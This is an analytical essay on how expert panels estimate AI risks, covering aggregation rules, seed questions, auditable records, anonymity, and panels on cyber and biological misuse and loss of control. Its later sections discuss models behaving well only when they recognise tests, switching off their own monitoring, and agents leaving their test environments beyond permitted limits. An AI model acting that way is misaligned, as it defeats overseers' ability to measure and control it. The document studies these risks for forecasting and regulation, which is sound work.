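Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, are among the method's best-known critics. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports their objection that ten seed questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. A reply with the same title, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), argues that their evaluation ignored the extensive public data on expert performance. Both sides have a point, because a pattern can be clear across 49 studies even if the weights in any one study are close to guesswork.

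Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts and judged the results with a proper scoring rule instead of Cooke's own measure. Performance weights without a cut-off beat equal weights by 13% to 19% on new questions, while weights with the optimised cut-off gained little or nothing. Calleo had made some of the simulated experts biased or overconfident, so the panels had differences in quality that weighting could use. In tests on language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) similarly finds equal averaging competitive when every model is strong but fragile once noisy models join. Performance weights without the optimised cut-off are therefore worth trying on a panel of mixed quality, with the equal-weight result published beside them.

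### Seed questions for AI risk

Good seed questions resemble the real ones and have answers that panellists can't look up. For a cyberattack model, they could include the number of ransomware victims in a quarter whose figures are not yet published, the share of novices who finish a task in an unpublished uplift trial, or the time the fastest team will need to solve a new hacking puzzle. Murray and colleagues suggest checking their risk models against trial results and data from companies that track attacks, and an organiser could use both as seeds.

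Ten questions about one new model's scores on ten benchmarks would be a poor set of seed questions, because anyone surprised by the model would get most of them wrong and look badly calibrated because of a single mistake. Calleo found this problem in published studies. One panel on political violence answered 21 seed questions, eight of which asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seeds in three such studies were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimate depends a good deal on how the analyst models the shared causes.

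Seed questions can't show who is good at estimating very small probabilities, because the scoring checks only the 5%, 50% and 95% points. They are more useful for ordinary quantities in a risk model, such as the number of criminal groups or the size of a ransom. An organiser could weight panellists by their seed scores on those quantities and weight them equally on the rest.

### Drawing from one expert at a time

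When a risk model multiplies several estimates from each panellist, the result can depend on whether the organiser averages across panellists before or after multiplying. For example, one expert might give each of an attack's two steps a 10% chance of success, and another might give each step 90%. Averaging each step first gives 50% for both steps and a 25% chance that the attack succeeds. Multiplying each expert's estimates first gives 1% and 81%, which average 41%. The results differ because averaging each step first also pairs one expert's low estimate for one step with the other's high estimate for the other step, a combination neither expert believes.

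Murray and colleagues avoid this in their cyberattack models by running a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert with equal probability, draws every number from the curves fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies them to get one possible yearly loss. Together, the results form a mixture distribution, which keeps both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

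A common shortcut is to average the experts' lower bounds and upper bounds separately. Cooke and colleagues call this "a very common and rather severe mistake". If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the averaged interval runs from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. A mixture of the two experts' distributions would cover 0 to 11, with most of the probability near the two ends.

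The equal-weight mixture also gives better central estimates than averaging the experts' medians. In one American study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, presumably because some guessed far too high, while the mixture's median was quite close to 200. Across the 49 studies, errors from averaging medians were typically 1.46 times as large as errors from using the mixture's median. This method doesn't require seed questions, but panellists must give intervals as well as best guesses.

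Mixing does not correct an error that every expert shares. Murray and colleagues add that their curves describe experts' uncertainty about average values, so the method probably underestimates the total risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling such extreme cases separately.

### What a lone median hides

A panel of seven people who all say 0.2% has the same median as the panel whose estimates ranged from 0.01% to 20%, but its mean is only one nineteenth as large. A reader who sees only "0.2%" can't tell which panel it came from, what the mean was, or how many panellists thought the developer's figure was too low.

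The full list shows that two of the seven put the risk above 2% and five put it below. This may be more useful to a regulator than any single average, because the regulator can see that a serious minority disagrees with the developer and whose reasons to read. Publishing every estimate under a code number takes almost no effort.

Delphi organisers usually report a median and a measure of spread, although the large 2026 study on AI risks reported means for its probabilities. Under the IDEA protocol, organisers usually give the second estimates equal weight and average the best guesses and bounds separately, a shortcut that SaferAI's mixture avoids. Tournament organisers tend to publish medians, and some weight forecasters by past accuracy or push the combined probability towards 0 or 1. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) repeats a claim by Good Judgment, the company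 that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, that the median of its superforecasters was 35% to 72% more accurate than any rival research team. That is a good reason to use medians for geopolitics, although the different ways of combining estimates mostly give similar results there.

The 2022 tournament's published figures are medians, so anyone who sets them beside the Delphi study's probabilities is comparing rules as well as panels.

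### Choosing the rule before the answers arrive

An organiser who sees the seven estimates first can choose 0.2%, 0.39% or 3.8% and give a respectable reason for each. This doesn't require dishonesty, since someone who expected a low figure will find the argument against outliers more convincing. Such an organiser can also choose how strongly to extremise, where to set the cut-off for weights and on what grounds to exclude a panellist. Software for Cooke's method includes a setting that changes how harshly poor calibration is penalised, and Calleo notes that existing guidance discourages using it to steer results.

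The organiser should therefore publish the rule, including any exclusions and the treatment of zeros, before collecting the first estimate. The rule should suit the decision. The organiser should use a mean if the regulator will multiply the figure by a loss, or the share of panellists with estimates above 2% if the question is whether the developer's figure is credible. Results under the other rules can go in an appendix, where a nineteenfold gap would be a reason not to rely on any one of them.

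Panellists who know the rule can also manipulate it. If the panellist who said 20% had answered 100%, the mean would rise from 3.8% to 15%. Someone who wanted a low geometric mean could answer one in a billion. The median resists both tactics. An organiser who uses either mean can set limits on the answers in advance and ask for a written reason for any estimate more than ten times higher or lower than the group's first-round median.

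## What an auditor can check in the record

A regulator who has a panel's estimates and its rule for combining them can redo the arithmetic, but people seldom dispute it. Someone who thinks the panel's 2% estimate is too low wants to know which belief led to it, and whether the panellists based that belief on a test, a comparison with past attacks or a guess.

Reasoning is auditable if a third party can trace the final figure back to stated premises, evidence and named choices, and find any step they reject. The auditor doesn't have to agree with the figure. Reasoning from a false premise can still be auditable, because the auditor can find the premise and work out how much the figure depends on it.

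Suppose two panellists both estimate a 2% risk. One writes "2%, because criminals already use AI", which an auditor can only accept or reject whole. The other writes that twenty groups will each try twice, that the developer's test suggests a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, and that it is reasonable to halve this chance because real networks have defenders the test lacked. An auditor who thinks defenders stop nine attempts in ten can change the half to a tenth and get 0.4%.

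The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has used formal elicitation for years. It defines the practice as a "systematic, documented and reviewable process", according to Sahlin (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. A panel's work can be documented without being reviewable, for example if three hundred pages of meeting notes don't show which argument changed which estimate.

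### What a complete record contains

| Item | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The exact wording of each question, with definitions | Whether the panel answered the developer's question, for example about total risk or only the added risk |
| The evidence pack | Whether everyone relied on one weak source, and whether the pack included the developer's own figure |
| Recruitment, refusals and dropouts | Whether the panel came from one school of thought |
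| Each panellist's first and final estimates, under a code | Who moved, how far and in which direction |
| The rationale for each estimate | Whether the reason supports a number of that size |
| Discussion notes, or the exact written feedback | What could have caused each change |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Whether the organiser removed inconvenient answers |
| The combining rule, with the date of its adoption | Whether the organiser chose it before seeing the estimates |
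| Conflicts of interest | Whether people with ties to the developer gave different answers |

Refusals to take part are easy to overlook. SaferAI approached 43 experts for its ransomware study and 34 did not join. Those figures show how few took part, but not how they differed from those who didn't. The panel may have lost the people who had seen the most test results, if specialists with contracts at AI companies declined because of confidentiality, or it may have lost sceptics who thought the exercise pointless. An organiser can ask everyone who declines for a one-line reason and publish how many gave each reason.

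Exclusions need a similar check. The organisers of SaferAI's pilot had a good reason to drop the two panellists who had misread the question, provided that they asked every panellist how they had read it. If they had asked only those with unusual answers, they would have missed any misreading that produced an ordinary answer.

Organisers should write the record as they go, since people who reconstruct their reasons later tend to tidy them up. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) covers the process from defining the problem to documenting the results and identifies who is responsible for managing each phase, so an auditor who finds a gap knows whom to ask.

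The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further in its November 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, which has ten steps. The ninth is to document the process and results, and the tenth is a participatory peer review, in which reviewers follow the work as it happens. These reviewers can object to a badly worded question before anyone answers it, whereas a later auditor can only report that the answers are unusable.

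The NRC tested a draft of this guidance on three real problems before publishing the final version. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), at an American national laboratory, wrote a separate report on how the draft was applied and what was learned. SaferAI's pilot, with its published list of limitations, served a similar purpose for AI.

### Following published figures back

Published panels on AI risk vary widely in how far a reader can trace their figures. The table compares the large Delphi study, SaferAI's two studies and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports the ninth survey of the institute's expert panel.

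| Study | Estimates | Reasons | Steps behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Delphi | Averages in the paper, plus a public data set | Three to five selected comments per risk, without names or codes | None, since panellists gave one probability for each level of harm |
| SaferAI's pilot (IDEA) | Each panellist's first and second estimates | Each panellist's reasons for the first estimates | One step of one attack |
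| SaferAI's ransomware study (IDEA) | Combined results, with some individual answers described | A summary by topic | Ten quantities at five levels of AI capability |
| Forecasting Research Institute's survey | Each group's median | A summary of each camp's arguments | None, apart from scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress |

An auditor might start with the Delphi panel's estimate of a 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks. This is the average of 84 people's answers, which the auditor should be able to examine in the public data set.

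The panellists' reasons are harder to trace. Saeri and colleagues say in their supplement that they chose the excerpts from comments panellists wrote in the second and third rounds, after reading other people's views. The excerpts therefore can't show what anyone thought independently.

The record does not show how panellists expected the harm to happen. They considered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, and gave one set of probabilities for all of them combined. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a panellist may have concentrated on whichever area was easiest to quantify, and that different panellists may have imagined different routes to the same threshold. An auditor who thinks AI-assisted bioweapons are unlikely, but doesn't think the same of costly cyberattacks, therefore cannot work out how much to subtract from the 21%.

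A few comments include the panellist's own numbers. One panellist, discussing discrimination by AI systems, put 70% on "substantial" harm and 30% on "severe" harm if companies and governments carry on as now. The panellist justified the 30% by citing a "meaningful risk" of large-scale, irreversible effects, such as the exclusion of whole groups from housing or healthcare. This describes severe harm, but it would justify 10% or 50% equally well. For the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, the probabilities in the same comment add up to only 80%.

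Three comments misstate the threshold for catastrophic loss as $20 billion. A fourth, on discrimination, treats $20 billion a year as the limit and suggests that losses would be hard to keep below it. Because codes are missing, an auditor also can't tell whether one panellist or several made the mistake.

An auditor can trace other claims in the study to their sources. Saeri and colleagues claim that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable, and they cite two American documents, a Bureau of Reclamation guide to dam safety and an account of the Army Corps of Engineers' guidelines on tolerable risk. The claim is probably right, but two documents from one country are weak evidence for "many". They also describe their panel's probabilities as broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with estimates on forecasting platforms, and cite a question on Metaculus, a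 public forecasting site. According to its title, the question is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The study's threshold for deaths is a thousand times higher, so an auditor can reasonably reject the comparison.

SaferAI's pilot makes individual estimates the easiest to trace, since a reader can match each panellist's first estimate to a reason. The ransomware study makes it easier to trace the final figure back to its parts. Murray and colleagues divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimate each part separately. An auditor can also see that four cybersecurity experts helped to choose the nine attack scenarios, but only one expert reviewed each model of risk without AI. Every later figure depends on those models, so an auditor with little time should start with them.

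The experts' reasons in that study are harder to connect to their numbers because Murray and colleagues group the arguments by topic. Nine panellists each make fifty estimates of four numbers, or 1,800 numbers a round, and a reader can't tell which of those numbers rest on the argument about LockBit's deposit.

A reader can check the headline result of the Forecasting Research Institute's May and June 2026 survey using the medians alone. The institute reports that rapid AI progress by 2030 would make an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity about five times as likely as slow progress would. The median expert's estimates fit that ratio for 2050 (1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress) and for 2100 (2% and 10%). But the estimates for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%, a ratio of more than twelve. The headline therefore understates how much the speed of progress matters over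 the period a regulator cares about most.

Other calculations need the individual answers. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Assuming such an event happens, the median chance of it happening by 2031 was 25%. A regulator might multiply the two and get about 16%, but each figure is the median of a separate list of answers, so perhaps no panellist would accept the product.

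The institute documents how it applies its rules, so readers can find and dispute them. For example, one question asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute explained that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

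Unlike the survey, the 2022 tournament on existential risk left an auditor too much to read. Its five million words of rationales would take about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, at 250 words a minute. Without an index linking each forecast to its rationale, an auditor will end up relying on somebody else's summary.

### Why a chain of steps is easier to check

Engineers have long analysed rare disasters by breaking them into parts, a method Jackson and colleagues trace to the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. Its analysts used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first failure to its possible consequences. They gave each part a probability and combined the probabilities.

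The same method makes it easier to see where people disagree about AI. In this invented breakdown of the 0.05% chance of success per attempt, each probability assumes that the attackers have completed the earlier steps.

| Step in the attack | Panel | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 10% | 10% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 50% |
| Gaining administrator control | 20% | 20% |
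| Reaching the valuable files | 50% | 50% |
| Finishing before the defenders react | 10% | 40% |
| All five steps | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Yearly chance with forty attempts | 2% | 7.7% |

The auditor agrees with four of the five numbers, and the fourfold gap comes entirely from the fifth, how quickly defenders react. Firms that investigate break-ins have evidence about that, so the two sides know what to look up. If each had given only a yearly figure, they would have known that they disagreed but not why. Breaking the estimate into steps also exposes accidental agreement. A second panel could reach the same 2% as the first by assuming twice as many attackers and half the chance of success, and the match would then be little evidence for the figure.

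Critics of this approach object that it adds false precision, because multiplying five plausible guesses produces a figure such as 0.05%, which looks more exact than any of them. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two and the errors are unrelated, the product could be wrong by a factor of nearly five, so the true chance might be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.24%. If all five guesses are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 32. This is a reason to publish ranges, as Murray and colleagues do, but not to prefer a single overall guess, which could be just as uncertain but would give readers no way to see it.

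The number of steps can also distort the result. Suppose a panel gives one step a 60% chance. If the organiser splits it into four smaller steps and the panellists, who don't like to sound certain, give each of them 80%, the product is 41%, even though the attack hasn't changed. An organiser can catch this by asking for an overall estimate before showing the panel the steps. If the two figures are far apart, the panellists should explain the difference in writing.

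A more serious objection is that the chain may leave out the way the harm really happens. Jackson and colleagues explain that the classical methods assume engineers can specify most failures in advance. That works for a reactor with well-understood parts, but an AI system operates in open-ended settings, makes decisions by an opaque process, and can fail in ways that hide the error. Leaving out routes and splitting a route into too many cautiously estimated steps both make the total too low, so an auditor should suspect that a detailed risk model underestimates the risk.

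Jackson and colleagues describe one remedy, a framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others. Assessors go systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the opportunities in its surroundings, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace routes to harm forwards from the system and backwards from the damage, write down their assumptions, and give risk levels in bands. This should find routes that a short list of familiar scenarios would miss, though nobody can prove that it finds them all.

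A simpler safeguard is for the panel to give "all other routes" its own line, with an estimate and a reason. If the listed routes add up to 2% and the panel puts another 1% on routes nobody has described, the auditor can see that a third of the total rests on a general suspicion. Auditors who disagree with that line can remove or double it and know what they have changed.

Detailed steps can also help attackers by showing where an AI system would be most useful to them. Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. A regulator might see every step, while the public sees the combined figure, the range and the number of panellists who disagreed.

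### Candour and names

Panellists are more likely to be frank if nobody can quote their estimates against them. A malware specialist who puts the yearly risk at 8% may lose consulting work with the developer, and a civil servant may not be allowed to give a figure in public. But an auditor who doesn't know who the panellists are can't check their expertise, their ties to the developer, or whether one of them also built the risk model the panel is supposed to check.

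The organiser can avoid much of this conflict by hiding who wrote which comment only from the panellists, and only while the rounds are running. This is enough for Delphi's protection against rank and charm, and the organiser and an auditor can still know who wrote what.

In the large Delphi study, panellists could choose whether and how to be named. Many became co-authors, another 54 agreed to be thanked by name, and at least 30 stayed anonymous. The published comments are all unnamed. Saeri and colleagues write that some panellists may work for organisations with a stake in AI, and that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them in aggregate limits the influence of such conflicts of interest.

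Aggregation does limit one person's influence on the average. Among the 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks, one panellist who answered 100% instead of 5% would raise it by about one percentage point. Ten panellists with a shared interest in a high figure could raise it by about eleven points in the same way, and because the panel is anonymous, a reader can't find out whether there were ten. Two co-authors list their employer as the bank that paid for the study. That is probably harmless, since a bank has no obvious reason to want a high or a low figure, but readers can judge this only because the paper names its authors and their employers.

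The easiest compromise is to give each panellist a random code and use it for every round and comment. Readers can then follow "panellist 14's" reasoning from first estimate to last without knowing who that is. They can also tell whether one person wrote all the comments about $20 billion.

Nobody can check for conflicts of interest from codes alone. To make that check possible, the organiser can give the list matching codes to names to someone outside the project, who shows it only to an auditor bound by confidentiality. The organiser can also publish a hash of the list, a short string calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered the list. The file should include some random characters, because otherwise a reader could test guesses at the names until one produced the same string.

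Publishing panellists' affiliations is useful but can reveal who gave which answer. The large Delphi study had nine panellists from leading AI companies and two from Africa, so publishing answers beside region, employer and speciality would identify some people. In a panel of only nine people, one of these details may be enough. It is safer to publish the names and declared interests of the whole panel in one list, and the estimates separately under codes.

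Even a summary can reveal one panellist's estimate. If an organiser reports that nine panellists gave an average of 3%, and that the average is 2% without the one who has worked for the developer, readers can work out that this person's estimate was 9 × 3% − 8 × 2%, or 11%. An auditor with the sealed list should compare the two averages privately and report only whether excluding that person changes the conclusion.

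Nuclear and food regulators have faced the same problem. The NRC's 2024 guidance covers how to handle experts' conflicts of interest and whether the documentation should identify the experts. The NRC says an elicitation aims to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views. To check whether a panel covers that range, an auditor needs to know at least where its members work and what they specialise in.

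EFSA applies a declarations-of-interest policy when it selects members of its standing scientific panels, and it looks for a balance of skills and perspectives. These rules cover permanent advisers, but a regulator could also apply them to people recruited for a single elicitation. EFSA also names the people who work on its methods. Its *Minutes of the 23rd web-meeting of the Working Group* (2014) list five outside experts who were drafting its elicitation guidance, including Anca Hanea, who helped to write the guide to the IDEA protocol, and Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who published their criticism of Cooke's weighting method a year later. The finished guidance includes Cooke's method as one of three protocols, and a reader who knows the names can take that history into account.

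The most useful precedent may be the guidance that the NRC's staff issued in 1996. It set out which elicitation procedures they would accept when the Department of Energy used expert judgment, as a supplement to data and experiments, to show that a burial site for radioactive waste met the rules. The department therefore knew what records to keep before it began. The EU's Code of Practice asks AI developers only for "state of the art" methods, so an official auditor who wants the first-round estimates from a developer's panel may find that nobody saved them.

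### Which design leaves the best trail

Of the three methods, Delphi could make reasoning the easiest to audit. Every argument that could have changed a panellist's mind passes through the facilitator in writing, so an organiser who keeps the files has nearly all of the reasoning. The large Delphi study left a weaker record than it could have because it asked for one overall probability per level of harm and published comments without codes. A Delphi panel that estimated the steps of a risk model, with a code on every answer, would leave a better record than any of the published studies.

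The IDEA protocol ranks second for ease of auditing, because its most influential part is a conversation. A transcript shows what people said but not which remark changed a silent panellist's mind, and people may speak less freely when recorded. Even so, SaferAI's two IDEA studies have left the most traceable figures so far, largely because their organisers broke the risk into steps. Doing so matters more to an auditor than the choice between Delphi and IDEA, and it would improve a tournament's record too.

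Of the three methods, forecasting tournaments leave the weakest record of reasoning, although their numbers are the easiest to verify. The platform stores each forecast with its time, and anyone can recalculate the scores once the answers are known. But a person with an excellent record on elections may have entered 2% for a cyberattack without recording a reason.

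## Misuse and loss of control as questions for a panel

The 2% estimate in the running example concerns misuse. A panel can check it step by step because criminals attack companies often enough for investigators to know their methods. A regulator may also want a second opinion on how likely a model is to escape the control of the people running it. Nobody has seen that happen on a large scale, and specialists disagree about what would count as an escape.

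### What panellists have to go on

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) breaks the likelihood of misuse into plausibility (whether a system can serve a given harmful purpose at all), performance (how well it does so) and observed use (whether people use it that way). Testers can study plausibility before release, researchers can measure performance in trials with volunteers, and investigators can look for actual use after release. A panel on malware can therefore draw on some evidence for each of the three.

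The evidence available to a panel is incomplete. Testers who fail to get a model to do something may just have used the wrong prompt, and investigators see only part of what criminals do because criminals hide their methods. Goldstein and Sastry ask whether non-disclosure agreements deter outside testers from speaking publicly. If they do, some of the best-informed people will be unable to explain their estimates to a panel.

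*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. People might hand over control passively, or a system might actively undermine attempts to control it. To estimate this risk, a panellist has to judge a system's capabilities and also its propensities, meaning how often and why it would use its abilities against its developers' wishes. The comparable question for misuse is about human motives, which police and insurers know something about.

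Tests give weak evidence about a model's propensities because it may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials in which a model could switch off its own monitoring, and it never does. If the trials resemble real use, the rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the model recognised 900 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only 100 trials are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. Two panellists who accept the same results can therefore set limits that differ tenfold if they disagree about how many tests the model recognised.

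Past events don't settle much either. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked for a starting probability of extinction or takeover by superhuman AI in sets of events that the arrival of such AI might resemble, but admits that the work lacks ideal theoretical grounding and doesn't treat the results as final. The starting probability depends largely on which events are chosen. A panellist who compares AI with earlier inventions that people expected to end the world will start near zero, while one who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species will start much higher.

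Specialists and generalists agree more when there are records to consult. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median probability of a catastrophe from natural pathogens was 1% among superforecasters and 0.85% among biorisk experts. For extinction from AI, the specialists' and generalists' final estimates differed by a factor of about eight.

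### Forecasting an epidemic

The most detailed elicitation on biological misuse is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then described thirteen capabilities that language models might gain and asked how each would change the forecast.

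| What the panellists assumed | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and checks on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

The generalists' answers were similar. The safeguards in the last row included keeping model weights (the files that make up a model) private, protecting models against prompts that get around their restrictions, and legally requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Taken at face value, the medians imply that these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

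Regulators can use this result more easily than the large Delphi study's estimates for "pragmatic" efforts, because the institute named the measures. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of those efforts short to avoid anchoring panellists on numbers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

The Forecasting Research Institute appears to have run the study as a survey, without any interaction between panellists. Neither its summary nor its memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, mentions a discussion, feedback or a second round. Without interaction, panellists can't herd, but they also can't correct each other's misreadings or share facts. The 0.3% is best treated as a first-round estimate.

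According to *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a critical blog post, about 1,500 people were invited and 46 of them, or 3%, finished. The organisers had told invitees to expect five to fifteen hours of work. The post's author considers the sample less biased than that of the 2022 tournament but still advises against relying on it much.

Most panellists expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But by April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team on the virology test, according to the institute, which ran the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The condition for the 1.5% forecast had therefore been met before the institute published it, so a regulator who quotes only the 0.3% is using the wrong forecast.

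*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a risk model to estimate that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI allowed an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and if a study of the practical obstacles to an attack also gave significant results. That sixfold rise is close to the panel's fivefold one, but the two estimates are not independent. According to the paper's acknowledgements, Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run a forecasting survey, and Ezra Karger contributed through discussions.

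### How the panel reacted to a trial

Unlike the 2025 study, a later study by the institute included a related question with a known answer. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models, a few of them with biosecurity safeguards removed. The table shows the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

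| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but were the least accurate. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

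The same people also forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, although the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 2025 study might have led one to expect about 1.5%, since models had by then passed the virology test. The 77 forecasters may have assumed that safeguards were in place, or may not have known about the test result. People may also be poor at predicting how they will react to evidence. The published figures can't separate these explanations, but they are a reason for caution when any panel predicts how its estimates would change after a given event.

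Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. A small change was reasonable. The trial's percentages match five successes among 76 novices without models and four among 77 with them, a difference of one person. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, which rules out the 27% that forecasters had expected but not a doubling of novices' chances.

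The spread of the estimates also narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues attribute this to both the trial's result and seeing other people's forecasts. Because respondents received both at once, it is impossible to tell how much of the narrowing was learning and how much was herding. Showing a random half of them only the trial's result would have separated the two. The follow-up resembled a short Delphi, with two private rounds and numerical feedback.

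Parry and colleagues define "human-caused" to include accidental laboratory leaks as well as deliberate attacks. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* also includes accidents, but only if the organism was engineered, so a leak of a natural virus would count only under the first definition. A regulator who wants an estimate for misuse alone has to ask about deliberate release separately.

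### Figures for loss of control

Published estimates for loss of control are fewer and vaguer. The closest in the large Delphi study is about 17%, for AI pursuing its own goals against human ones. The more widely quoted 21.5% is for "dangerous capabilities", a category defined to include harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures. Readers therefore can't tell from the average how many panellists were thinking of terrorists and how many of runaway AI.

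The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about catastrophes caused by AI in May and June 2026, but the figures that the Forecasting Research Institute highlights don't separate misuse from loss of control. As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have used the IDEA protocol to elicit numerical estimates about loss of control. SaferAI's two studies with human experts were both about cybercrime.

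When the institute set up its adversarial collaboration on AI, it wanted to ask about the loss of humanity's long-term potential as well as about deaths. Its team struggled to find satisfactory resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", according to a member posting as Jhrosenberg in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*. Deaths are easier to count, but people could permanently lose control of AI systems without a mass killing, and a question about deaths would miss that. It would also include deaths from AI-assisted wars that people started.

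An IDEA panel would need to break loss of control into a chain of steps, but there is no public catalogue for this comparable to the one of attack methods that SaferAI used. As a starting point, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that researchers estimate the chance of success of each promising control strategy. Panellists could estimate how often each safeguard fails and then, as with the steps of a cyberattack, how often the others fail when one does. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, but a system that gets past one has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, all three fail in one case in forty, compared with one in a thousand if the failures were independent.

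### Questions from agents that left their test environments

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, left their test environments in several incidents during 2026. Because of these incidents, a panel estimating the risk of a loss-of-control catastrophe can also ask questions about smaller, related events and have answers within months.

"Will it happen again next year?" would be a poor question, because almost everyone would answer yes and the result would separate nobody. These questions would tell a regulator more:

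| Question | Who supplies the answer | What it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| In what share of runs will a new model act on systems outside its permitted area? | An outside evaluator, at its next scheduled test | How often the model oversteps its limits |
| How much will that share change if the evaluator makes the test look like ordinary work? | The same evaluator | Whether test results carry over to real use |
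| After the next reported departure, how many hours will have passed before staff noticed? | An official or independent investigation | How quickly people can regain control |

The question's wording has to separate an agent that gets round a barrier from one that gets out because somebody set the test up wrongly. Either might cause damage, but a badly built test is better evidence about the developer's security than about the model. An agent told to hack a practice target that then attacks a real one is harder to classify, since people told it to hack but it went beyond the limits they set. The organiser should decide how to count such cases before anyone forecasts. The institute's panel had a similar problem when its question on blocked releases didn't cover a government order against models already on sale.

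Questions that resolve on a developer's own disclosures have another weakness. A company that investigates thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't look, so forecasters would partly be predicting how candid the company is. Questions that resolve on an outside evaluator's tests, with a known number of runs, avoid this problem.

Recent incidents can also distort long-run estimates, because experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns of this and recommends Bayesian methods, which update an expert's probability by a set rule when evidence arrives. Suppose two panellists agree that a particular test result is three times as likely in a world heading for a loss-of-control disaster as in one that isn't. The result should then triple each panellist's odds of disaster. One who started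 at 10% moves to 25%, and one who started at 0.1% moves to 0.3%. The first estimate is still about 83 times the second, down from 100 times.

To learn which of two panellists is the better guide, the organiser needs a test whose result they predict differently. Suppose the first gives a 50% chance that agents will cross their limits far more often in disguised tests, and the second gives 5%. If this happens, the result favours the first panellist by ten to one. If it doesn't, the result favours the second by about two to one. Either result would be evidence of how well they judge AI systems' behaviour, but not of whether such behaviour leads to catastrophe.

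### Which design copes with which risk

IDEA suits misuse best, especially cybercrime. A malware analyst knows how long an attack takes to write, and an insurer knows what victims pay. When they meet, each can share facts that the others lack and can check. The organiser can also break the problem into steps drawn from known attacks and ask for a separate estimate for each.

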